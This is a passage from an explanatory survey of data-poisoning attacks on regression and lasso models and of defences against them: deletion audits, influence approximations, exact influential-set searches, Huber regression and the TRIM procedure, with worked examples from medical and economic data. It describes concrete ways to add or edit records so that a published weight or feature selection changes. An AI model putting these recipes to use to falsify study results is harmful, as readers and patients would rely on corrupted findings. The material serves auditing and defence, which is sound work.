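The stock-market model was barely better than guessing even on clean data, so it had little accuracy to lose. The differences among the other models are large, and Costa and colleagues do not claim to know why. Finding the attacks took less than a second on average for every dataset except spam. The attacks are probably not the worst possible, since the software searched for good solutions without proving they were the best.

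These attacks aimed to increase the model's loss on clean data, which makes them easier to detect than an attack on one weight. Anyone with a trustworthy test set will notice if a biopsy model loses ten points of accuracy. But the results suggest that keeping all values in range does little to protect a logistic model when an attacker can supply 5% of the data.

Costa and colleagues also calculated a lower and an upper limit for each weight, to help software search for the worst possible attack. These limits hold whatever records the attacker adds, provided the number of added records is fixed and their values stay in range. They are too wide to be useful to a reader of the table. On the biopsy data, the average distance between the lower and upper limit was 11.7, so the odds ratio across a feature's full range could vary by a factor of more than 100,000. The limits also can never confirm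 a weight's sign, because a model with all its weights at zero always satisfies the conditions that define them.

Guedes-Ayala and colleagues (2025) extended poisoning of ridge regression to datasets that mix numbers with categories, as medical records usually do. They could find exact solutions only for toy examples, so they used a fast approximate method for anything larger.

### Changing which features the lasso selects

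An attacker can also change which features appear in the table. The lasso minimises half the average squared error plus a penalty α times the sum of the absolute weights. A feature gets a nonzero weight only if its covariance with the errors left by the other selected features exceeds α. A feature just below this limit looks as irrelevant in the table as pure noise, but a tiny change to the data is enough to give it a nonzero weight.

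In the earlier lasso example, two features had a correlation of 0.95 with each other, and their correlations with the label were 0.50 and 0.48. With α at 0.1, the lasso gave them weights of 0.40 and 0. Suppose there were 300 records, and somebody adds four in which the first feature is 1, the second is −1 and the label is −2. Each value looks ordinary in its own column, but the four records lower the first feature's correlation with the label to 0.47 and raise the second's to 0.50. The weights become 0 and 0.40, so the lasso now selects the second feature instead of the first.

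Xiao, Biggio and colleagues (2015) attacked the lasso in *Is Feature Selection Secure against Training Data Poisoning?*, a separate study from their work on label flips. Their models detected malicious PDF files by counting how often each of 114 keywords occurred. The researchers trained the models on 300 files, tested them on 5,000, and repeated this five times. The attacker added files with fixed labels and chose their keyword counts, up to 20 per keyword, to increase the model's error.

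To measure the effect on selection, they compared the 30 features with the largest weights before and after the attack. Their index is 1 if the two lists are identical and 0 if they overlap no more than random lists would, here about 8 features. For the lasso, the index fell almost to 0 when poisoned files made up less than 5% of the final training set, or about 15 files. At 20%, or 75 added files, the lasso's classification error had risen from 2% to 20%. Adding random copies of training files with the wrong label did far less harm.

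Ridge regression, which keeps every feature, was more robust. The elastic net, which combines the two penalties, was also more robust in terms of classification error, but its choice of features became unstable almost as quickly as the lasso's. Xiao and colleagues suggest that ridge does better because it spreads weight more evenly over the features, so each record affects the ranking less. They also point out that the lasso's reputation for robustness comes from its resistance to random noise. It achieves this by using few features, which introduces some bias, and an attacker adds more.

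The paper's conclusion that attackers can "almost arbitrarily control feature selection" goes further than its experiment. The attack scrambled the list of selected features as a by-product of increasing the error. It did not add or remove a specific feature of the attacker's choice.

Li, Lai and Cui (2020), in *On the Adversarial Robustness of LASSO Based Feature Selection*, consider an attacker who can edit both labels and feature values, and who wants to suppress some features, promote others and leave the rest unchanged. A standard way to find such edits is to calculate how each one would affect the weights and improve the edits step by step. This is difficult with the lasso because its penalty has a sharp corner at zero, where a small edit may have no effect. Li and colleagues replace the penalty with a smooth approximation that becomes more accurate as the calculation proceeds.

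The method was tested on 60 gasoline samples, with the lasso predicting octane rating from measurements at 401 wavelengths. Neighbouring wavelengths are highly correlated, so the lasso has many nearly equivalent features to choose from. The attack suppressed two wavelengths used by the model trained on unaltered data, kept two others close to their original weights, and added two whose weights had been zero, so a chemist reading the result would have looked for the wrong chemical bonds.

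The model also explained less of the variation in octane on test samples, 69% instead of the original 98%. Without the original figure for comparison, 69% might seem respectable. The attacker in this experiment was trying to promote all the remaining wavelengths at once, and a more modest aim might have reduced accuracy less.

### Seeing the data before choosing the records

Nearly all of these attacks assume that the attacker can see the full dataset before acting, but a hospital contributing to a shared registry may not have that access.

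An attacker who sees the clean data can be much better at changing which features the lasso selects. Deng, Garg and colleagues (2020), in *A Separation Result Between Data-oblivious and Data-aware Poisoning Attacks*, compare two attackers who may add the same number of records of the same limited size. Both know the fitting method and the distribution of the clean data. The data-aware attacker sees the clean records before choosing what to add, while the data-oblivious attacker must choose before the clean records are drawn. An attacker succeeds if the added records change the set of features the lasso selects. Deng and colleagues prove that, for certain normally distributed data, even the best data-oblivious attacker is significantly weaker than a data-aware one.

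A data-aware attacker needs fewer records because they can target a feature that is already close to being selected. Suppose a dataset has 400 records and 1,000 standardised features unrelated to the label, and the lasso selects a feature once its covariance with the label exceeds 0.2. By chance, the highest covariance among the 1,000 features will probably be about 0.17. A data-aware attacker can find that feature and push it over the limit by adding about four records in which both the feature and the label are 2. A data-oblivious attacker has to pick a feature without knowing its covariance, which will probably be close to zero, so they need about 22 such records for an even chance of success.

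Deng and colleagues found the same pattern in experiments on artificial and real data. They also found that attacks improved gradually as the attacker knew more of the dataset, but on some datasets an attacker who knew 20% of the records did hardly better than one who knew none.

Keeping the training data secret is of little use against someone who wants to ruin the model, but it helps more against someone who wants to slip a false risk factor into the table. This explains the apparent conflict with the experiment on PDF files, where Xiao and colleagues found no substantial difference between attackers who saw the training data and attackers who had only a similar sample of 300 files. Their attacker wanted to increase the overall error, and records that do this for one sample tend to do it for another from the same source. Deng and colleagues' attacker benefits from accidents of one particular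 sample, such as an irrelevant feature that happens to be close to the limit.

That second motive is plausible in medicine. Deng and colleagues imagine a pharmaceutical institute that wants an irrelevant feature to appear to contribute to a disease so that it can advertise a medicine for it. If the institute must submit its patients' data before seeing anyone else's, it has to guess which feature will be easiest to promote. If a registry lets contributors download the combined data and then send in late records or corrections, the institute can use that data to choose the feature.

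## Auditing a weight by asking how few records it rests on

A deletion audit is useful for checking a published table when the data may already have been altered and there are no originals to compare them with. The analyst searches for the smallest group of records whose removal would overturn a reading, usually the sign of one weight. If that group is large, a few invented records cannot have created the reading. If it is small, the analyst has a short list of records to check. The audit resembles the fragility index, except that the analyst removes patients instead of changing their outcomes. It requires the records, so a reader with only the printed table must ask the analyst to run it.

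### What a surviving sign rules out

Suppose an attacker added k records to an honest dataset and turned a negative weight positive. Removing those k records would restore the honest dataset and the negative weight. So if a weight keeps its sign under every removal of up to k records, adding k or fewer records cannot have created that sign. This is true whatever values the added records contain and whatever the attacker knew. It also holds for logistic regression and the lasso, because the only requirement is that the same data always give the same weights.

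In Studies A and B, deaths among patients with the factor do the most to keep the weight positive, so the analyst removes those records until that group's death rate falls below 8%.

| | Study A | Study B |
|---|---|---|
| Removals that reverse the sign | 22 (2.2%) | 18 (0.45%) |
| Removals that end statistical significance | 2 (0.2%) | 4 (0.1%) |

Study A's weight stays positive no matter which 21 patients are removed, so 21 invented patients cannot account for its sign. In Study B, the limit is 17 patients.

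This is consistent with the 158 invented patients it takes to reverse Study B's sign, because that attack pushes the weight in the opposite direction. Lowering the recorded weight by adding patients is hard because the attacker cannot remove any of the 48 deaths among patients with the factor. Creating the weight is much easier. A hospital that started with 30 deaths among 382 patients with the factor (7.9%) could have produced exactly the recorded table by inventing 18 more deaths.

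The audit proves less about edited records, because removing k of them does not restore their original versions. A surviving sign therefore shows only that the reading agrees with a fit to the untouched records. Suppose that in the original data for Study A, 48 of 488 patients with the factor died, and 52 of 512 without it, which gives a slightly negative weight. Somebody then takes 12 of the patients who died without the factor and records them as having it, which produces Study A as recorded. The weight is now positive, and it stays positive when those 12 records are removed, because the death rates in the untouched records are 9.8% with the factor and 8% without it. An attacker who edits nearly every record a little, as in Mei and Zhu's attack on the lake data, leaves almost no untouched records to fit.

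The audit shows nothing about records that an attacker removed. Suppose an analyst left out of Study A 23 patients who lacked the factor and died. The complete data would have had a death rate of 12.05% without the factor and 12.00% with it, but no deletion from the remaining records could reveal this. The analysis must instead count how many added patients would reverse the recorded sign, which is 23 in Study A and 158 in Study B. If a feature's values have no limits, one added record can be enough, so only an outside source such as an admissions list can rule out a harmful omission.

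### Adding up the influence of single records

With several features, an analyst cannot try every group. A dataset of 400 records has over a billion groups of four, and checking them at one second each would take more than 33 years, as Broderick, Giordano and Meager (2021), in *An Automatic Finite-Sample Robustness Metric*, point out. They use an approximation instead. Each record gets a multiplier of 1 in the fitting calculation, and removing the record means lowering its multiplier to 0. The analyst calculates how fast the weight changes as the multiplier begins to fall, and assumes that it goes on changing at this rate all the way to 0. The result is the record's influence. For least squares, removing record i lowers weight j by roughly

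Aⱼᵢ × rᵢ

Here Aⱼᵢ is the effect of the record's label on the weight, as in the calculation for changed labels. The residual rᵢ is the label minus the model's prediction. A record has a large influence only if it has leverage and the model predicts its label badly.

The analyst then adds up the records' influences, starting with the largest, until the total exceeds the weight. In Study A, each death with the factor has an influence of 0.88/500 = 0.00176, so the approximation gives 23 removals. The true number is 22, because each removal makes the group smaller and increases the effect of the next one.

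The last step is to remove the chosen records and refit the model. If the sign reverses, the analyst has proved that removing this many records can reverse it. If it does not, removing another group of the same size still might.

The approximation also works for logistic regression and many other methods, though it can be less accurate for them. For the logistic version of Study A it gives 27 removals, although 22 are still enough. In *On the Accuracy of Newton Step and Influence Function Data Attributions*, Rubinstein and Hopkins (2026) explain that influence functions often underestimate the effect of removing records. They analyse an alternative that takes more computation, the Newton step, which recalculates how sharply the remaining data constrain the weights. The Newton step is exact for least squares. For logistic regression with normally distributed features, they prove that it is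 much more accurate than influence functions when the features far outnumber the removed records. Study A is the opposite case, with one feature and many removals, and the Newton step improves the estimate only from 27 to 26.

Broderick and colleagues applied their method to well-known economics studies. In a trial of small loans in Mexico, removing one record out of about 16,500 reversed the sign of the estimated effect on household profit. In a trial of Medicaid in Oregon, removing less than 1% of the data reversed the sign for certain health outcomes. Other results held after the removal of 5% or even 10% of the records.

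### Greedy search and masked records

A greedy search recalculates after each deletion. It tries removing each remaining record, refitting the model each time, and permanently deletes the one whose removal moves the weight furthest towards zero. It repeats this until the weight's sign changes. Recalculating can reveal that far fewer removals are enough. *Towards Practical Robustness Auditing for Linear Regression* (Freund and Hopkins, 2023) reports that, in simulated data with 1,000 records and four features, the influence approximation needed 922 removals to reverse a sign, while greedy search needed 409.

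Greedy search can still miss records that matter only as a group. For example, a model with one feature and no intercept, fit to a small invented dataset, has a least-squares weight of exactly 1.

| Records | Feature | Label | Residual |
|---|---|---|---|
| A matching pair, each | 6 | 9 | 3 |
| One stray record | 2 | 20 | 18 |
| 24 ordinary records, each | 1 | −2 | −3 |

Removing the stray record lowers the weight to 0.63. Removing one of the pair lowers it only to 0.72, because the other still holds the line in place, but removing both lowers it to −0.29. Statisticians call this masking, meaning that each record in the pair hides the other's importance.

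Greedy search deletes the stray record first and can't put it back. It then deletes one of the pair, which leaves a weight of 0.1, and needs a third deletion to reverse the sign. The influence approximation does worse. It gives influences of 0.36 for the stray record, 0.18 for each of the pair, and negative values for all the other records. The positive influences total 0.72, which is less than 1, so an analyst would conclude that no removal could reverse the sign, even though removing two records is enough.

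Greedy search can also fail on real data. In *Provably Auditing Ordinary Least Squares in Low Dimensions*, Moitra and Rohatgi (2022) studied house values in 506 census tracts around Boston. One model estimated the effect of zoning land for large lots, adjusted for crime. Greedy search removed 90% of the tracts to cancel the weight, when removing 27% was enough. Those 27% all had low crime rates, and the other 73% had no large-lot zoning, so the weight depended on a difference between two kinds of neighbourhood.

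A heuristic's failure to find a small group of records whose removal would change the conclusion does not prove that none exists. Researchers have made this mistake in print. Freund and Hopkins describe a study of incarceration in the American South that reported that at least 19% of its data would have to be removed to change its conclusion. The figure came from influence software, which can only show that removing a given number of records is enough. Freund and Hopkins found a group of less than 6% that would change the conclusion. In a study of economic growth, they reduced a reported minimum of 5% to about 3%.

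### Limits that hold for certain

To reassure a reader, an analyst needs a lower limit, a number of removals below which the sign provably cannot change. For a single yes/no feature, Freund and Hopkins give a fast method that finds the exact minimum number of removals needed to change the sign. If the weight is positive, the best records to remove are always those with the highest labels in the group with the feature and those with the lowest labels in the group without it. The analyst sorts each group by label and tries every way of dividing k removals between them, for different values of k. In seven trials of small loans, the exact minimum ranged from 1 removal in Ethiopia and Mexico to 15 in Mongolia.

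Moitra and Rohatgi simplify the mathematics by letting the analyst remove a fraction of a record. Even so, they prove that, under a standard assumption about computing, the time needed to solve the problem exactly must grow exponentially with the number of features in the worst case. Their practical methods give upper and lower limits on the answer for models with two or three features. For 116 of 156 models of the Boston data, the limits were within a factor of two of each other.

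Freund and Hopkins tried general optimisation software on larger problems. It often found small groups of records to remove, but it gave no useful lower limit for the incarceration study (48 dimensions) or the economic growth study (211). They also developed a method based on how strongly the records can line up in any one direction. On the simulated data with four features, it certified that at least 102 removals were necessary, far below the 409 that greedy search had found. It did not improve on their other methods for any of the real datasets.

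In *Robustness Auditing for Linear Regression*, Rubinstein and Hopkins (2024) obtained the first useful lower limits on how many records a weight rests on for real datasets with many features. They split the effect of removing a group into the sum of its records' influences and a correction for how the removals change the other records' effects. Sorting the records by influence gives the largest possible sum exactly. The correction is hard to maximise but usually small, so a rough upper limit on it is enough.

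This limit becomes useless when features represent categories, such as countries, because removing every record from one country leaves nothing to determine that country's weight. A second version of the method handles the categories separately. Both versions give valid upper and lower limits for any dataset. These limits nearly meet when the records greatly outnumber the features and the data have no extreme values, but they can otherwise be far apart. Rubinstein and Hopkins leave logistic regression to future work, so an analyst with a logistic model and several features still has to rely mostly on searches that offer no certificate.

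### An exact search for one weight

Konrad and Kuschnig (2026), in *Finding Most Influential Sets*, solve a narrower problem exactly, and very quickly. They begin by removing the other features' contribution from both the label and the feature of interest, using predictions from those other features. This leaves a model with one feature x and no intercept. For each record, let w = x × r and c = x², where r is the residual, and let T be the total of c over all records. Removing a group lowers the weight by exactly

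(sum of w in the group) / (T − sum of c in the group)

Removing a group of records can change the weight a lot, either because the group's w values are large or because little variation in x remains to determine the weight. The second effect causes masking, and no record's individual influence captures it.

To find the best group of k records, the algorithm repeats a few steps:

1. Start with a ratio of 0.
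2. Give every record a score of w + ratio × c.
3. Select the k records with the highest scores.
4. Put the selected group into the formula above, and use the result as the new ratio.
5. Repeat from step 2 until the selected group stays the same.

In the example with the matching pair, T is 100. The stray record has w = 36 and c = 4, and each record in the pair has w = 18 and c = 36. A search for the best two records to remove goes as follows.

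| Round | Ratio | Score, stray record | Score, each of the pair | Selected | New ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 36 | 18 | Stray and one of the pair | 54/60 = 0.90 |
| 2 | 0.90 | 39.6 | 50.4 | The pair | 36/28 = 1.29 |
| 3 | 1.29 | 41.1 | 64.3 | The pair | 1.29 |

The first round makes the same choice as greedy search, but the second round can undo it. The final answer is the best possible. If another pair had a ratio above 1.29, its scores at 1.29 would have a higher total than the chosen pair's, and the algorithm would have selected it in the third round.

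Konrad and Kuschnig compared the algorithm with a full search on small simulated datasets, more than 10,000 for each design, and it found the best group every time. It chose 100,000 records out of a million in less than 0.2 seconds. On the Mongolian loan trial, greedy search made an early choice that left it well short of the largest possible effect. In most of their other datasets, greedy search came close to the right effect size but often selected different records, which matters to an analyst deciding which records to inspect.

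The result is exact only if the contribution of the other features stays fixed. In a full refit, removing records also changes how those features predict the label and the feature of interest. The intercept counts as one of these other features, so for Study A the algorithm keeps the original averages and gives 23 removals, while a full refit reverses the sign after 22. The difference is small here but could be larger with many correlated features, so the analyst should refit the whole model without the selected records.

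### Cash transfers and night-time lights

Researchers have tested many of these methods on data from Progresa, a Mexican aid programme that gave money to poor households. The original study compared 320 villages randomly assigned to the programme with 186 left out. Angelucci and De Giorgi published the results in 2009, with separate regressions for poor and non-poor households in three periods. The weight of interest is the programme's effect on household consumption, measured in pesos. The programme can also affect non-poor households indirectly.

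Azar, Feldman and Nadler (2025), in *Robustness of OLS to sample removals*, audited these six regressions with greedy search, then repeated the audits with Huber regression, which limits the influence of badly predicted records. The table combines their counts with the minimums that Rubinstein and Hopkins certified for least squares.

| Households and period | Records | Weight | Certified minimum | Removals found | Removals found with Huber |
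|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-poor, first | 4,543 | −5.53 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Non-poor, second | 3,769 | 23.19 | 17 | 21 | 124 |
| Non-poor, third | 4,191 | 21.12 | 20 | 26 | 162 |
| Poor, first | 10,781 | 16.53 | 119 | 224 | 570 |
| Poor, second | 9,489 | 28.65 | 126 | 314 | 817 |
| Poor, third | 10,368 | 32.52 | 178 | 555 | 1,145 |

For non-poor households in the first period, removing five records (0.11%) can reverse the sign, and the certificate proves that removing four cannot. This weight was not statistically significant in the original study, even at the 10% level, so a careful reader would not have relied on its sign. The second period is more worrying because the estimated effect is much larger, yet removing 21 records (about 0.55%) can reverse it. For poor households, who received the money, removing up to 118 records cannot reverse the sign in any of the three periods.

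The other much-audited dataset comes from Martinez's 2022 study of whether autocracies exaggerate their economic growth, which compares official output figures with satellite measurements of each country's lights at night. The dataset contains 3,895 records from 184 countries between 1992 and 2013. One weight, about 0.021, corresponds to autocracies overstating growth by 35%. The influence approximation found 136 records whose removal reverses the weight's sign, and greedy search found a set of 110. Rubinstein and Hopkins certified that at least 29 removals are necessary. Greedy search gives only an upper bound, but together with the certified lower bound it places the true minimum between 0.7% and 2.8% of the records.

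### Why some datasets are fragile

Azar and colleagues argue that such results do not reveal a general weakness of least squares. They prove that removing a small share of the records can change the weights only slightly if the data are well behaved. This means that the records are independent draws from the same population, extreme values are very rare, and no feature is nearly a combination of the others. The largest possible change in a weight is then at most roughly proportional to

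(k/n) × log(n/k)

where k is the number of removals and n the number of records. They checked this on 442 diabetes patients, using the weight for body mass index in a model of disease progression. As greedy search removed up to 44 patients, the weight changed at about the rate the formula predicts.

In the Progresa data, average consumption among non-poor households in the second period was 226 pesos, but the 21 households that greedy search removed averaged 2,670. The highest figure was 5,801, more than 20 standard deviations above the average. In the night-lights data, the removed records came mostly from a few countries and from the earliest and latest years. Records from the same country are correlated, so removing several of them is more like removing one large observation than several independent ones.

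Results from Huber regression support this explanation. It needed about two to six times as many removals in five of the six Progresa datasets, and 170 instead of 110 in the night-lights data. These counts come from greedy search, so removing fewer records could be enough. Extreme values are probably an important cause of the sensitivity, but Broderick and colleagues found that trimming extreme outcomes from the Progresa data did not necessarily reduce it.

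Broderick and colleagues also attribute fragile signs to a low signal-to-noise ratio, meaning a weight that is small compared with the scatter in the data. This can happen even if the model is correct and the data contain no gross outliers. It is compatible with Azar and colleagues' proof, which limits how far a weight can move but does not guarantee that a small weight keeps its sign. If one feature and the noise are both normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, their formula shows that removing the best-chosen 1% of a large dataset moves the weight by at least about 0.039. With 10,000 records, a weight of 0.039 has a z of 3.9, which most readers would consider overwhelming evidence of an association, yet removing 100 records is enough to cancel it. More records would raise z without increasing the percentage that must be removed.

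### Testing whether the influence is excessive

Every dataset has a most influential set, the small group of records whose removal would change the estimate most, so finding one is not in itself evidence of a problem. *Testing Most Influential Sets* (Konrad and Kuschnig, 2025) provides a test of whether the set's influence is larger than chance would explain. One of its examples is the finding that rugged terrain hinders economic development in most of the world but not in Africa, a result that may depend on two small island nations.

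The test compares the observed influence with the distribution of the largest influence that unaltered random samples would produce. This is an extreme-value distribution, which is not even approximately normal. If the features and residuals have few extreme values, or if the set of records grows with the sample but more slowly, the largest influence follows a Gumbel distribution, in which very large values quickly become improbable. If the set has a fixed size and the data have heavy tails, it follows a Fréchet distribution, in which enormous values remain possible.

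The analyst first chooses between these distributions by estimating how heavy the tails are. The next step is to set the suspect records aside, divide the rest into blocks, and find the most influential set in each block. The influences of these sets determine the location a and scale b of the distribution, with a correction because a block is smaller than the full sample. For a Gumbel distribution, the chance of an influence at least as large as the observed one, d, is

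1 − exp(−exp(−(d − a)/b))

If a is 0.03 and b is 0.004, the chance of an influence of 0.04 or more is about 8%, so the analyst would not call an influence of 0.04 excessive at the usual 5% level.

An excessive result means that the suspect records probably did not arise in the same way as the others, though the cause could be a typing error or an unusual hospital rather than tampering. Records that pass the test may still have been altered, because an attacker who imitates genuine extreme records in heavy-tailed data could have a great deal of influence.

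### Following up a bad audit

If an audit finds that a weight depends on only a few records, that is a reason to inspect them, but it doesn't prove tampering. A handful of records may determine a weight's sign because somebody invented them, because the association is weak, because a hospital entered a value in the wrong units, or because a small group of patients really does respond differently. Broderick and colleagues advise against discarding a fragile result and suggest treating it as less likely to apply to a somewhat different population. Konrad and Kuschnig recommend checking the influential records for duplicates, unusual combinations of values and a common source.

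Such an inspection can expose attacks that other checks miss. In the earlier example with two features correlated at 0.95, an attacker moved all the weight to the irrelevant feature by adding 17 identical records to 1,000. Each added record has about ten times the influence of a typical genuine record on the false weight, so the 17 would come first in a list sorted by influence, and that many identical rows would be hard to explain innocently.

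In Study A the list is less specific, because all 60 deaths with the factor have the same influence and removing any 22 of them reverses the sign. The audit still makes checking easier, because if somebody created the positive sign by inventing 22 patients, all 22 must be among those 60. An auditor who picks ten of the 60 at random and looks them up in the hospital's admissions list would have only a 0.6% chance of missing every invented patient.

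## Refitting with methods that tolerate bad records

A deletion audit gives the analyst a list of records to check, but sometimes nobody can check them, for instance because a vendor keeps the originals. The analyst can then refit the model with robust regression, a group of methods designed to limit the effect of a minority of bad records. These methods don't require the analyst to know which records are bad, although most need an estimate of how many there are.

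### What a guarantee must cover

A guarantee supports an interpretation of the weights only if it limits the error in each one. Suppose every fitted weight is guaranteed to be within r of the weight that unlimited unaltered data would give. Any fitted weight with an absolute value above r then has the right sign, while a smaller one might have the wrong sign. Two positive fitted weights are in the right order if they differ by more than 2r.

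Deciding whether a feature matters at all is harder. *Outlier-robust Estimation of a Sparse Linear Model Using Invexity* (2023) shows that an analyst can recover the right features, with the right signs, if every nonzero true weight is more than twice the error limit r in absolute value. The analyst drops every feature whose fitted weight is r or less in absolute value. This removes all irrelevant features, because their true weights are zero and their fitted weights can be off by at most r. Features with true weights above 2r in absolute value stay in, because their fitted weights must be above r. The analyst may also drop relevant features whose true weights are smaller than that.

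Many guarantees limit the prediction error instead, which says much less about the weights when features are correlated. For two standardised features with correlation ρ, a change in the weights that adds e² to the average squared error can move either weight by as much as

e / √(1 − ρ²)

In the earlier example with true weights of 0.5 and 0, the best possible average squared error was 0.75. The table shows how wrong one weight can be if a guarantee lets this error rise by 1% or 25%.

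| Correlation between the features | r if the error may rise by 1% | r if the error may rise by 25% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.09 | 0.43 |
| 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.50 |
| 0.80 | 0.14 | 0.72 |
| 0.95 | 0.28 | 1.39 |
| 0.99 | 0.61 | 3.07 |

At a correlation of 0.95, r is 3.2 times as large as for uncorrelated features, and the correlation inflates standard errors by the same factor. A 25% limit on the prediction error then doesn't guarantee that either weight has the correct sign.

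*Noise in Classification* (Balcan and Haghtalab, 2020) describes a case where accurate yes/no predictions do imply accurate weights. If the features are uncorrelated, have equal spreads and follow a bell-shaped or similar distribution, the share of cases on which two linear classifiers disagree is proportional to the angle between their weights. With normally distributed features, disagreement on 2% of cases means an angle of 3.6 degrees. If both sets of weights are scaled to length 1, no weight can differ by more than about 0.06. This guarantee covers the relative sizes of the weights but not the odds ratios, and medical features are rarely uncorrelated.

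### Huber loss

In least squares, a record pulls on a weight in proportion to its feature value times its residual, so a larger residual means a larger pull. Huber loss also squares small residuals but grows linearly beyond a cut-off c, so a record's pull cannot exceed c times its feature value. Software usually fits the model by repeated least squares, reducing the influence of records with residuals beyond the cut-off after each fit, until the feature weights settle.

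The earlier model has one feature, no intercept, 100 genuine records and a weight of 0.5. A common cut-off is 1.345 times the spread of the genuine residuals, or about 1.16 here. The table shows the weight after somebody adds a single false record, assuming the feature and the noise are normally distributed. The last column shows the weight after the analyst drops the record with the largest least-squares residual and refits.

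| False record | Least squares | Huber | Largest residual dropped |
|---|---|---|---|
| x = 1, y = −1,000 | −9.41 | 0.49 | 0.50 |
| x = 5, y = −10 | 0.00 | 0.43 | 0.50 |
| x = 100, y = −50 | −0.49 | −0.49 | −0.49 |

Huber loss almost eliminates the effect of a record with an absurd label if its feature value is ordinary. It fails when the feature value is absurd, because the limit on the record's pull on the fitted line is c times that value. In the last row, that limit is 116, while the 100 genuine records together can pull back with only about 62. The line therefore passes so close to the false record that its residual shrinks to less than 1 and the record no longer looks wrong.

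The breakdown point of a method is the smallest share of bad records that can make its estimate arbitrarily wrong. For least squares, one bad record is enough. One is also enough for Huber regression if feature values can be false. If only labels can be false and the single feature is normally distributed, the breakdown point of Huber regression is about 24%, because the attacker has to corrupt the labels of all the patients with the most extreme feature values. In the cash-transfer data, reversing a sign usually took many more removals with Huber regression than with least squares. That data suited Huber regression well because the treatment was a yes/no feature and the extreme values were in the labels.

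### Trimming and the TRIM procedure

Least trimmed squares discards suspicious records. The analyst decides how many records to keep, then looks for the group of that size that some set of weights fits best. Keeping just over half the records gives a breakdown point close to 50%. But the discarded records must include all the bad ones. *Doubly Robust Feature Selection with Mean and Variance Outlier Detection* (2021) points out that an adversary can otherwise keep at least one outlier in the fit. *A General Family of Trimmed Estimators for Robust High-dimensional Data Analysis* (2016) leaves how to choose the amount of trimming to future work.

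Finding the best group exactly is also slow. *Hardness and Algorithms for Robust and Sparse Optimization* gives evidence, based on a conjecture about another hard problem, that no fast method can always do it. Most software uses a shortcut, and the best-known version in research on poisoning is TRIM, by Jagielski, Oprea and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating Machine Learning*. If the data contain n genuine records and p false ones, TRIM works as follows:

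1. Pick n records at random and fit the model to them.
2. Calculate the residual of every record, including those left out.
3. Keep the n records with the smallest residuals and refit.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the error stops falling.

Suppose somebody adds 13 false records with x = 2 and y = −2 to the 100 genuine ones. A random 100 of the 113 records will typically include 11 or 12 false ones and give a weight of about −0.01. The false records then have residuals of about −2. Around five genuine records have residuals larger in size, so TRIM discards those five and eight of the false records. The next fit gives a weight of about 0.15, which makes the residuals of the remaining false records larger. The following two fits give about 0.42 and then 0.50, by which point TRIM has discarded all 13 false records.

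The procedure always stops, because the error falls in each round and there are finitely many groups of n records. Wen, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *With Great Dispersion Comes Greater Resilience*, calculate that it could take exponentially long in the worst case, but Jagielski and colleagues never needed more than a few dozen rounds.

TRIM may also stop at the wrong answer. With the false record at x = 100, a random starting set of 100 of the 101 records will include it 99% of the time, and TRIM will then discard a genuine record instead. Starting from many small groups helps, since a random ten records would miss the false one 90% of the time. Wen and colleagues' method, Proda, fits many random groups, improves each fit by trimming and chooses the model with the lowest error. Jagielski and colleagues' experiments did not include values as extreme as x = 100, because every feature lay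 between 0 and 1.

The researchers tested TRIM on 1,400 records from each of three datasets, covering warfarin doses, loans and house prices. False records made up between 4% and 20% of the training data. In most tests, TRIM's prediction error was within 1% of the error without poisoning. Older methods were unreliable: on the house data, the attack multiplied ridge regression's error by up to 60, and Huber regression made it another 3.28 times larger. The researchers told TRIM how many records were false, which a defender usually won't know. Wen and colleagues suggest assuming 20% as a worst case, but this would discard a fifth of the patients in a clean dataset.

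### When a valid guarantee allows the wrong sign

Jagielski and colleagues also prove a guarantee. If α is the number of false records divided by the number of genuine ones, and TRIM finds the best possible group, then the average squared error on some share 1 − α of the genuine records is at most

1 + α / (1 − α)

times the error of the honest model. For α = 20% the factor is 1.25. The theorem needs no assumptions about the attacker or the distribution of the features, which makes it unusually general, but it does not limit the error in the weights.

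Adding 20 false records with x = 2 and y = −1 to the same 100 genuine records gives a least-squares weight of about 0.06, which is far too small but correctly positive. The false records have residuals of about −1.1 in this fit. About a quarter of the genuine records have residuals larger in magnitude, so TRIM discards 20 genuine records and keeps all the false ones. The weight falls to −0.14 and, after a few more rounds, settles at about −0.2, which has the wrong sign.

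A better search wouldn't help, because the wrong answer has the smaller trimmed error. Its squared residuals add up to about 51, while those of the 100 genuine records with the correct weight add up to 75. The theorem still holds, because it allows an average squared error of up to 0.94 on some set of 80 genuine records, and the average on the 80 that TRIM kept is about 0.54. On all 100 genuine records the average is 1.23, which is higher than that of a model that ignores the feature, so a clean test set would expose the problem.

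*Stealthy Poisoning Attacks Bypass Defenses in Regression Settings* (Carnerero-Cano, Muñoz-González and colleagues, 2026) found that existing defences fail against attacks designed to be inconspicuous, and that some are worse than using none.

### Logistic weights shrink towards zero

Logistic regression breaks down differently. In *The Breakdown Behavior of the Maximum Likelihood Estimator*, Croux, Flandre and Haesbroeck (2002) prove that adding a fixed number of false records cannot make the weights arbitrarily large, however extreme the records are. But an attacker can bring all the weights as close to zero as they like by adding two records per feature. For a model with 12 features, 24 records are enough, however many patients the dataset contains.

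The proof adds a pair of records for each feature. Both records have the same extreme value of that feature and zeros elsewhere, but one is labelled 1 and the other 0. Any sizeable weight would make one of the two labels almost impossible, so the maximum-likelihood weight is tiny. For example, suppose a model has no intercept and one feature that is 1 or −1 equally often, and fitting it to 1,000 records gives a weight of 0.5. Adding one pair at x = 100 reduces the weight to 0.09, and a pair at x = 1,000 reduces it to about 0.0002.

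The standard error gives no warning. In the example with x = 100 it stays at about 0.06, so z falls from 7.7 to 1.4 and the table shows what looks like an ordinary factor of no importance. This agrees with Lu and colleagues' finding that an attacker needs far fewer records to shrink a logistic weight than to exaggerate it. The lasso makes the problem worse, because it sets small weights to exactly zero. *Robust Parametric Classification and Variable Selection by a Minimum Distance Criterion* (2011) shows that a few outliers can make it miss relevant features for this reason. (If the attacker can replace genuine records instead of only adding false ones, the weights can grow without limit, because the remaining records may separate the two outcomes perfectly.)

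Croux and colleagues suggest a simple remedy that uses only the features. The analyst finds the three quarters of the records that lie closest together, measures every record's distance from their centre, and fits the ordinary logistic model without the distant ones. In 1,000 simulated datasets of 100 records, both true weights were 0.141. After the researchers added 11 extreme records with reversed labels, the ordinary weights averaged about 0.02, while the remedy's averaged about 0.14. The ordinary model's accuracy fell only from 64% to 59%, even though each weight had shrunk by more than 80%. On clean data, the remedy roughly doubled the mean squared error of the weights, about as much as discarding half the sample would.

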